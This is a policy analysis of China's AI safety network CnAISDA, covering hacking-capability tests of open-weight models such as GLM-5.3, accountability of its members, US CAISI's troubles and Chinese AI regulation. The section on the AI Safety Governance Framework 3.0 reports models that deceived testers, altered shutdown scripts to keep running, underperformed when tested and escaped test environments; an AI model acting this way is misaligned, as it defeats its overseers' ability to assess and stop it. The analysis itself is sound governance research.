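Here *p* is a model's chance of solving the task and *θ* is its rating. If model A solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Model B, rated 400 points higher, has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91 per cent of the time. Adding a new model need not change the existing ratings much, whereas on the Shanghai laboratory's scale adding a strong model lowers the others' ratings.

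CnAISDA could borrow this approach without giving orders to anyone. Each member would keep its own tests but add a few dozen common tasks to link the results. The members would also have to agree on test conditions such as time limits, because different limits can give the same model different scores. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 hacking tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit.

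Public benchmarks already do some of this. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into an attack, the two institutes scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent and Kimi K3 at 32 per cent. Z.ai's model card lists nearly identical scores of 24.4 and 32.2, but the company may have copied the older figures rather than replicated them, since the card explains only how Z.ai tested GLM-5.3.

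China's main work on common tests is happening outside the network. The standards committee TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, which Sheehan expects to become central to how the party-state deals with frontier risks.

### Continuity

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it was released. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although officials had reportedly told it in June to pause publication. Repeated tests can reveal trends. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

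Some of CnAISDA's members sustain their own testing. CAICT has run its benchmark since 2024, and the Shanghai laboratory updated most of its risk areas after seven months. This work would probably continue if the association disappeared, which is an advantage of the design, but it also means that the association does not sustain the tests. The association's own future is less certain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

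### The CAC's tests before release

The Chinese state can see models before release without CnAISDA, because the CAC, the main AI regulator, already requires registration and testing. Sheehan notes that technical standards prescribe how to carry out the tests. Asia Society calls registration the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services. Developers of large language models must also undergo security assessments. For these, the CAC works with CNCERT, the national coordinator for cybersecurity emergencies, and with response teams linked to the industry and police ministries.

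CnAISDA has no known role in this system. CAICT may have one, since it tests and certifies products for the industry ministry, but it would act for the ministry rather than the association.

The CAC designed its tests mainly for "content security", to keep AI from undermining China's existing controls on what people can read and publish online. The AI Safety Governance Framework reflects the CAC's more recent interest in other risks. TC260 and CNCERT published a second version in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in it growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a third version and also reported that the CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI.

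A framework of this kind lists risks, which somebody then has to turn into standards and then tests. It is unclear whether this work has gone far enough that developers must show their models will not help with a cyberattack, or whether they still face mostly political questions.

Open-weight models also don't fit the system well, because the CAC approves services and a file of weights is not a service. Z.ai would probably have to register anyway, since it sells access to its models as well as publishing them, but a company that only uploaded weights to a foreign website might not have to.

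### One release, step by step

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at hacking. The case shows who could test the model at each stage.

1. **Before the announcement**, only Z.ai and the people it invited could use the model. In its model card, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies took part in trials that found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Staff of a CnAISDA member were therefore involved, but as partners of the developer. Tsinghua is also not a distant judge of Z.ai, which CAISI notes was founded by Tsinghua researchers.

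2. **On 14 August**, Z.ai announced the model and held back the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it wanted about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. During the delay Z.ai gave access to selected partners. The CAC could have demanded tests of any public service built on the model, though whether it did is unknown. CnAISDA could have asked for access, and Z.ai could have refused.

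3. **After the two weeks**, Z.ai published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts. Every CnAISDA member with enough hardware could now test the model without permission. CAICT's regular round had taken place in June and July, so it would have had to test GLM-5.3 outside its schedule or wait.

4. **From mid-September**, foreign results appeared. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In late October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, as described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute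 followed on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

By then nobody could withdraw the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the published weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

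The Chinese government could have stopped the release at any earlier point. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that it has the means, legal or otherwise, and concludes from earlier releases, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. But officials may have allowed those releases without measuring the risk well. Some Chinese legal scholars want a more formal procedure. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed security assessments and export controls for frontier open-source technology, and would generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that such tiered rules were not yet law. Concordia AI judged in October that China's new AI export controls would not end open-weight releases.

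#### The same release with a UK-style institute

If Beijing had had an institute like Britain's, and Z.ai had agreed in advance to give it early access, Z.ai would have contacted the institute when it noticed the unexpected rise in hacking ability. The institute's own staff would have tested a version without safeguards, since anyone can try to remove the safeguards from published weights. They would then have tested the safeguards separately to see whether these at least slowed unskilled attackers.

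Two weeks might not have been long enough for a full assessment. AISI and CAISI published their limited assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its launch, but CAISI did not finish its full assessment of GLM-5.2 until 22 days after its release. The 30 days in the American order would be enough for a full assessment if the developer granted all of them.

The institute could then have advised Z.ai to wait longer, or warned the makers of vulnerable software. Like the British and American institutes it was modelled on, it could not have forbidden the release, so other parts of government would have had to act on its findings. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used its export control rules, not a decision by CAISI, to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5.

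A UK-style institute would have had no more legal power over Z.ai than CnAISDA had. But if Z.ai had signed an agreement with the institute, officials would have received an assessment while they could still prevent the release, and it would have come from testers Z.ai had not picked. Without an agreement, the institute could not have tested the model until Z.ai released the weights.

### Whether testing after release is enough

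Waiting until a model's weights are released has some advantages. Testers with the weights can run the model as often as they like, retrain it and try to remove its safeguards without asking the developer. That is better access than AISI and CAISI had to Kimi K3 before its weights came out. A network costs little and could start at once, because its members already had teams and tests.

Several independent teams may notice what one would miss. Irregular and the Japanese institute ran different tests on GLM-5.3, and both found a marked advance, although both teams were foreign and no network coordinated them. But three attacks out of 13 and a doubling of ability at writing attack code can't be put on one scale, so the results show that the model is more dangerous than earlier ones but not by how much. If CnAISDA's members all tested the same model, they would have the same problem, and each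 would use scarce computing power. Some duplication is worthwhile, provided that the teams can compare their results afterwards.

Another argument is that China can wait because American models are ahead. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which may give Beijing time to stop its own companies' releases. But the lead is short, and AISI's figures suggest that it is shrinking. Individual Chinese models can also improve quickly. Five weeks after CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had the same base model but different further training. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. An official who relied on the July assessment would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3.

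The advantage of testing published weights also lasts only as long as companies publish them. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. If other developers closed their best models, CnAISDA's members would depend on those developers for access both before and after release.

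Asia Society expects that talks between the American and Chinese governments could push China to concentrate testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA's members, and would welcome this. Fewer testers would make common methods easier to agree on and give companies an obvious place to send a new model, though companies would still have to send it before publishing the weights.

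## To whom the network answers

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines a body as accountable when it has to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Bovens calls the party that explains the "actor" and the party that judges the "forum". A forum can be a minister, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing out information.

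An organisation can be transparent without being accountable. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes long reports on its tests, but an ordinary reader cannot make it justify them. State control also differs from accountability, because a ministry can direct a think tank in advance through orders, money and appointments without ever asking it to explain a result.

Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition doesn't require a democracy. A Communist Party committee could be a forum if it questioned a laboratory's director about a bad test. China may hold CnAISDA to account in ways that foreigners can't see, so they can only look for signs that somebody is responsible for doing so.

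CnAISDA's founding initiative calls for "transparent and accountable" cooperation on AI safety, but the text under that heading gives no one the right to question or judge the participants.

### Legal status and the link to the NDRC

The evidence of official support has grown since the launch. At first it consisted mainly of the founders' own statements. In its newsletter on the first three months of 2025, Concordia AI noted extensive coverage in state media but no public endorsement yet from a government representative. In October, AI Frontiers reported that an official of the NDRC, China's planning agency, had confirmed the support.

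The claim that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC still depends on Sheehan's unnamed informants, however, because backing does not prove supervision. The NDRC's role in AI is also unclear. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group on AI policy across the government, but could not confirm it.

If the NDRC supervises the association, it may not be well placed to judge its technical work. Asia Society describes the commission as mainly interested in data centres and industrial policy, and not primarily technical. Its officials could ask whether CnAISDA had embarrassed China at a conference, but they would need help to decide whether a test had missed a dangerous capability.

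Registering as a social organisation would make CnAISDA legally accountable to a supervising body in its field and a civil affairs department. Under China's Regulations on the Registration and Administration of Social Organisations, as revised in 2016, an association normally needs approval from the supervising body and registration with the department. It must have a charter, an address, full-time staff, lawful funds and at least 30 institutional members, or 50 members in total if some are individuals. Each year it must send a report to the supervising body and then to the civil affairs department, which can suspend it or cancel its registration.

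Sheehan describes CnAISDA as under the NDRC but outside the government, which would fit an association with the commission as its supervising body. But its eight institutions are far short of the required 30, and adding the ten experts on its website brings the total only to 18. CnAISDA may have many unlisted members, or an exemption, which the State Council can grant. It may also operate from Tsinghua without being a separate legal entity, in which case the university would presumably be responsible for its contracts and money.

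These are guesses based on the rules. They are easy to check in the Ministry of Civil Affairs' public database of registered organisations, where an entry would name the supervising body.

### Eight members with different superiors

The members' own superiors are easier to identify. CAICT and CCID answer to the industry ministry (MIIT), the Institute of Automation to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Tsinghua and Peking University to the education ministry. The city of Beijing and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), so both have reason to ask what it does. The two Shanghai members also have state backing.

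This works well enough when members work separately, but badly for anything they do together. If CAICT runs a test badly, for example, MIIT can demand an explanation.

Suppose CnAISDA assures foreign institutes that a new Chinese model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The Shanghai laboratory ran the test, a CAICT researcher summarised the results, and a Tsinghua professor presented them abroad. A month later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. The laboratory had tested an earlier version, and nobody had noticed the difference. MIIT can question CAICT and the education ministry can question Tsinghua, but CAICT and Tsinghua can each truthfully reply that checking the version was someone else's job.

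Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

- Hold the organisation itself responsible. This is simplest when the organisation has a legal status of its own, and CnAISDA's is unknown.
- Hold the person at the top responsible. CnAISDA has no known head.
- Hold every member responsible for the whole. Bovens thinks this can suit small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. CnAISDA is small, but CCID would have had no say in how the Shanghai laboratory ran its test.
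- Judge each participant on their own contribution. This is the fairest method and the one that fits CnAISDA best, but it fails when the mistake is a check that nobody had been told to make.

The separate lines of authority meet higher up. Sheehan writes that real power in the Chinese system lies with the party, which works through direct reporting lines and party committees inside state organisations. After an attack on a hospital, senior leaders could and probably would question everyone involved. They are much less likely to take an interest in a misleading summary that does no visible harm, but such mistakes are the ones a safety body most needs to catch early.

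### Laboratories that build what they test

Two members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, both develop and test AI models. The Shanghai laboratory publishes the Intern family of models, and BAAI built Wu Dao, one of the largest models in the world when it appeared in 2021.

A laboratory in this position has an interest in the results. It could test its own models leniently or choose tests on which its competitors do badly. It also helps set the danger lines, and the Shanghai framework calls for suspending development or deployment of a model in the red zone, so a strict line could stop the laboratory's own research. If competitors gave it early access to their models, it would learn their commercial secrets.

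There is no evidence that either laboratory has distorted a result. The Shanghai laboratory left its own models out of both its big risk reports. This avoids the awkwardness of grading itself, but it means those models have no published grade in the series. Since the Intern models are mostly open-weight, another member could test them with the same methods and publish the results.

Developers everywhere test their own models, and their expertise is useful. The conflict of interest matters more for a body that claims to be a national counterpart to Britain's institute, which does not sell or release frontier models. CnAISDA could reduce the conflict by barring members from assessing their own models or competing ones, but someone would have to enforce that rule.

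### The company safety commitments

The best test of CnAISDA's accountability so far is a set of promises by AI companies. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of AIIA, an industry alliance that Singer and colleagues describe as guided by MIIT. CAICT recruits companies for its tests through the alliance. The firms included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and the younger companies DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

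The table lists the pledges, as Concordia AI summarised them, and the kind of evidence that would show whether a company had kept each one.

| Pledge | Evidence that a company kept it | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Give resources to a dedicated safety team | Staff numbers, budget, a named head | Only if the company publishes them |
| Test models rigorously, for example by red-teaming | Methods and results | Only if the company publishes them |
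| Strengthen the security of data, software and hardware | An independent audit | Rarely |
| Be more transparent and enable external oversight | Published policies, access for outside testers | Mostly |
| Advance research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots | Papers and tools | Yes |

CAICT asked the companies for details of what they were doing, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluations, with a deadline of 15 March 2025. It cited the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples and encouraged the companies to share their own methods for assessing risk. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious.

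CAICT's questions to companies were a first step toward accountability. But CAICT asked them to compile good practice, not to judge whether companies had broken their commitments, and the commitments had no binding enforcement. CAICT also relies on companies to submit products for its voluntary tests, so it has a reason not to shame them.

The commitments reappeared under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. It then became less clear who was supposed to check compliance. Of the four members that presented the new version, only CAICT is known to have promised any testing.

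AI Frontiers gives no reason for DeepSeek's absence from the second version. The company may have objected to the new wording or not got round to signing. Its December 2024 promise presumably still stands, since a second version does not cancel the first. If the commitments had a proper forum, someone would have asked DeepSeek about this and the company would have had to answer.

The evidence on compliance is better for a different set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Zhipu signed them at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed in early 2025. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The Seoul signatories promised safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds, so an outsider can check whether a company has a framework and whether it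 includes thresholds. The Chinese commitments put less weight on thresholds. A company could keep them all by having a safety team and running tests, and still release a model that its own team considered dangerous.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which was largely in line with the 2024 pledge on testing. It may have had reasons other than the pledge, and it chose for itself how long to wait.

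CnAISDA could make the commitments much more meaningful without new legal powers by publishing an annual list of what each signatory had promised, what evidence it had supplied and which questions it had declined to answer. This would impose a mild penalty on signatories with bad entries.

### Ministers and Parliament in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a much clearer line of accountability. Bovens gives Britain as an example of a system in which civil servants answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. AISI is part of a ministry, so this applies to its staff.

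Parliament has used that chain, with mixed results. A minister had to answer the 2025 question about AISI's remit. But the director kept the Business and Trade Committee waiting almost two months to confirm a meeting, and evidently felt little pressure from it. Still, the committee knew whom to write to, and it made its complaint public.

A committee cannot dismiss the director, but it can embarrass the minister, who can put pressure on the institute. Bovens describes the same indirect route for ombudsmen and audit offices, which can expose failures but usually leave it to parliament to act on them.

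The British chain of accountability is weakest where the institute's work is secret. If AISI privately warned ministers about an unreleased model and they ignored the warning, members of parliament might never know to ask about it.

### Political pressure on the American centre

An institute that answers to politicians is also vulnerable to them. The American centre, CAISI, had such a bad year in 2026 that a Chinese official could reasonably cite it to argue for a network.

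Collin Burns lost the top job in April because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP* that he was still onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead.

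In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites several people familiar with the matter. Asia Society describes the halt as a pause while the government put a new executive order into effect.

The effect was visible almost at once. That month the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models, and lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell reports that Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", so the public heard CAISI's verdict from the company it had tested.

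The pause did not stop CAISI from publishing an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September. Such work has political support. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones, and cited a newspaper report on the restrictions. But a centre that can publish on foreign models while staying quiet about American ones will struggle to persuade anyone abroad that it is neutral.

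Fall resigned in July after about three months, leaving the centre without a permanent leader, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In August the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The latest account is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The head of its parent institute was also its acting director, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear the White House could alter or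 mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

The objection is strong. Being a government institute did not protect CAISI's leadership or its freedom to publish, and the new reporting line makes it harder to say who would be responsible if a finding disappeared. In that respect the American centre has become more like CnAISDA, whose supposed place under the NDRC also rests on unnamed sources, not a published order.

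A network has one advantage here because it has no single head to remove. An official who wanted to stop Chinese safety testing would have to deal with the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and BAAI separately. This would protect a network of private universities and independent foundations well, but it offers much less protection in China, where two of the members belong to a ministry and the party has its own committees inside state organisations.

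Pressure on the American centre also became public. Officials talked to reporters, and by August Congress was asking on the record why the reports had stopped. Congress has not got the centre to resume publishing, so this is accountability with very weak consequences.

Pressure on CnAISDA's members would be harder to detect. For example, there is no evidence that anyone told the Shanghai laboratory to drop the coloured zones from the overview in its February 2026 report, and the researchers may have had a technical reason for doing so. A foreign reader can write to the laboratory to ask, but may not get a reply.

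## Influence on policy inside China

CnAISDA has influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without it. Chinese officials now worry about AI escaping human control, as CnAISDA's experts do, but that alone does not show that CnAISDA changed their minds. Officials could have heard the same warnings from the experts before the association existed, from a member institution acting alone, or from the news.

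Xue Lan, for example, had strong government connections before CnAISDA launched. If he persuaded the State Council to require tests for biological risks, the influence would be his own. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results convinced the council, some of the influence would be the laboratory's. CnAISDA would deserve credit only if it had added something, such as a joint proposal from all eight members or a meeting that Xue could not have obtained as a Tsinghua professor.

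No such proposal has been made public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because advice to China's leaders is often confidential. The bodies that draft a policy are easier to identify, since official announcements often name them.

### The July 2024 decision

At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership set out its economic and social plans for the next five years. The resulting decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", as Singer and colleagues translate it. The party listed this goal alongside public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and did not specify which AI risks it meant.

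The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The decision could therefore be a commitment to deal with catastrophic risks or just a broad promise to regulate AI.

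According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA is "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". It does not supply the rules, compliance tests, power to stop developers, or accident procedures that a supervision system needs. Many observers had expected a Chinese safety institute that would test frontier models.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes binding rules and runs the registration system. Its standards committee, TC260, published guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the guidelines call for a company to prepare a response team, hold drills, monitor its models, and grade any incident on a four-level scale. The company then contains the problem, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model, and reports significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines cover harmful content, data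 breaches and cyberattacks, but not loss of control over AI.

The party has been building its supervision system, though mostly for familiar risks and without CnAISDA. This is a failure of the association only if officials meant it to be that system, which is doubtful. Chinese experts were calling for an institute in June 2024, before the decision, and Sheehan attributes the campaign for one to fear of exclusion from the international network. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes CnAISDA's loose form as a sign that the government had not fully decided on its approach to AI safety, or preferred to leave things as they were.

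### Who wrote the policies of 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main measures since CnAISDA's launch. Published accounts of these measures by Concordia AI, Sheehan and Singer, and others don't describe any contribution from CnAISDA as an organization.

| Date | Measure | Who issued or drafted it | Part played by CnAISDA's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Party leadership | None known |
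| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT, guided by the CAC | Likely, since leading laboratories and universities contributed |
| October 2025 | AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Legislature | None known |
| March 2026 | AI safety working group | TC260 | Shanghai AI Laboratory's director is chair, a CAICT official is a vice-chair |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC, jointly with other agencies | None known |
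| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, two CAC bodies and others, guided by the CAC | Possible, but the announcement names no member |
| November 2026 | Announcement of faster AI legislation | NDRC | None known |

#### The Politburo session

The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Two months earlier, in Paris, CnAISDA had called for early warning of catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues thought a recent speech by Xi suggested that the people around CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

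The resemblance is slight, however. Any government plans warning and emergency response for epidemics and floods, and the party had already grouped AI with such hazards in July 2024.

TC260's later *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows much clearer signs of influence, but by the leadership on the regulators. Its fifth principle calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, in the same order as the Politburo's readout. Officials drafting a Chinese policy document have good reason to repeat the leadership's phrases, regardless of CnAISDA's views.

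The same principle ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control. Xi used that phrase at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and the expert committee that Xue Lan chaired had used it in its ethical norms of 2021. Sheehan writes that principles from the science ministry's expert committees have shaped the language of major documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative. This is probably the best example of a CnAISDA figure influencing policy, and it happened years before CnAISDA existed. (The phrase is also common enough that Xi's speechwriters may have got it from somewhere else.)

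#### The Cybersecurity Law and later warnings

In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. But it is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China points out that it creates no new obligations for developers, so the association would have changed little even if it had written the whole article.

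The CAC's guidelines on AI agents, from May 2026, are more specific. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The term may refer only to an agent deleting the wrong files or buying the wrong goods, which is much less serious than the human extinction Andrew Yao has warned about.

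In September the warnings became more frequent. Concordia AI reported on the 10th that the CAC had warned about loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. On the 13th the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. TC260 published the third version of its framework the next day.

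These warnings came shortly before talks between Xi and Trump, and after a summer in which American models had broken into outside systems during tests. Both events gave officials reasons unrelated to CnAISDA to speak about AI risks.

#### The NDRC's announcement

CnAISDA reportedly comes under the NDRC, so if the association has influence anywhere, it should be there. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-technology department, said that China was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of a model. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision, would ease the burden on developers.

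Wang also called for countries to cooperate on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to risks, which is close to what CnAISDA proposed in Paris. But *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, does not mention the association or identify who advised the NDRC, so CnAISDA could have contributed privately.

### Frontier risks in TC260's frameworks

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA's launch. The framework already stated that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. CnAISDA therefore cannot have put loss of control on the regulators' agenda, although its future experts may have helped put it there.

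None of the three versions is binding until TC260 turns its recommendations into technical standards or regulators turn them into rules.

The second version, from September 2025, deals with frontier risks in more detail. It adds the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and it warns that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer describe its main countermeasures:

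- Developers should keep sensitive material about such weapons out of the training data.
- People should keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system's operation.
- Systems should have "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

Only the first of these clearly applies before a model exists, and it is hard to carry out because ordinary biology textbooks help both doctors and poisoners. A circuit breaker works on a service that its developer runs, but not on an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. For such models, the framework recommends little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

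Version 2.0 also has a system for grading risks from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where and how widely people use the AI, and how intelligent it is. These criteria suit a hospital's diagnostic system better than a frontier model whose developer publishes the weights without knowing who will use them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds would fill this gap because they start from the harm a model could help to cause.

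CNCERT coordinated the many organisations that helped to write version 2.0. The acknowledgements list influential technical bodies close to the government, leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer's analysis does not mention CnAISDA, although Singer had led the main study of it four months earlier and would probably have noticed its name. They do highlight a recommendation to establish an AI safety assessment system. If officials had regarded CnAISDA as the beginning of such a system, that recommendation would have been a natural place to mention it.

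Version 3.0, from September 2026, seems more like a response to recent events. TC260 describes models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities, refuse instructions and take resources without permission. It cites industry reports of models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or escaped a test environment and broke into real systems. It also warns that AI which improves itself might develop faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for work towards shared norms on catastrophic risks.

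CnAISDA's experts would surely welcome all of this, but the incidents could have persuaded TC260 without them. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two drafting bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, and mentions other institutes and companies without naming them. The framework calls the World AI Cooperation Organization an authoritative platform for international cooperation. China proposed that organisation after CnAISDA's launch, so CnAISDA may already have lost influence in the one field where officials gave it a clear role.

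### TC260's AI safety working group

The evidence of influence by CnAISDA's members is much better. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, known as WG9. Before that, a group for emerging technologies had handled the subject along with others such as quantum computing. Concordia AI lists the leaders of the new group:

- Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is chair.
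- Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair.
- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT is a vice-chair.
- Sheng Xiaobao, of a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, is a vice-chair.
- Hou Yuanwei, of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, is a vice-chair.

Zhou and Wei are both CnAISDA experts, so two of the five people who lead China's standards work on AI safety, including the person in charge, belong to the network.

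Someone who chairs a standards drafting group can influence which risks get a standard, what counts as a test and what score is good enough. This is real power, though it works slowly. After the first framework came out, TC260 took four months to draft a plan for the standards that would implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

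At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. But TC260's priorities for the year, published four days later, were mostly about more immediate problems, including agent safety, guardrails, personal data, services that imitate human companions and the grading of AI applications. None specifically addressed biological weapons or loss of control. Either the chair's influence has limits or Zhou chose to begin with standards that everyone could accept.

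Another priority was a way to assess how mature an organisation's AI safety capabilities are. In July 2026 Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" at CnAISDA's workshop. If the model is connected to that priority, the laboratory may have been developing a national standard through TC260 and using CnAISDA to show it to foreigners. In that case the association would have publicised the policy but not shaped it. No source confirms the connection, and the similarity could be a coincidence.

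Concordia AI lists Zhou and Wei under their own institutions. They would probably have got their posts without CnAISDA because of those institutions' record in testing. The other three leaders did not need CnAISDA membership to get theirs, and several CnAISDA members, including Peking University and CCID, have no one in the leadership.

### Those who can test and those who can decide

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the Chinese and American governments. The people who know most about testing frontier models mostly can't act on what they find, and the agencies with that power don't have the specialists to run the tests. A government needs to evaluate models, judge the danger to national security, weigh the effects on industry, deal with other countries and get a decision from its top leaders. Asia Society says no Chinese body combines these functions.

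If the Shanghai laboratory found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it could not order the developer to withdraw the model. The CAC could act against a public-facing service that used the model, but might have no one who could judge the biology. The NDRC could convene the ministries, though it knows more about data centres than about pathogens. The foreign ministry could warn other countries, but it relies on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, to understand the technical issues.

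CnAISDA includes the testers but has no known authority over any of these agencies, though it could still help by knowing whom to call. A warning might travel faster through the CAC, which serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the top leadership quickly.

The gap is slightly narrower than the phrase suggests, because the industry ministry has CAICT and the Ministry of State Security takes part in cyber testing. WG9 also narrows it by putting two of the main testers inside a committee that writes standards for the regulator, though it gives neither of them the power to stop a release.

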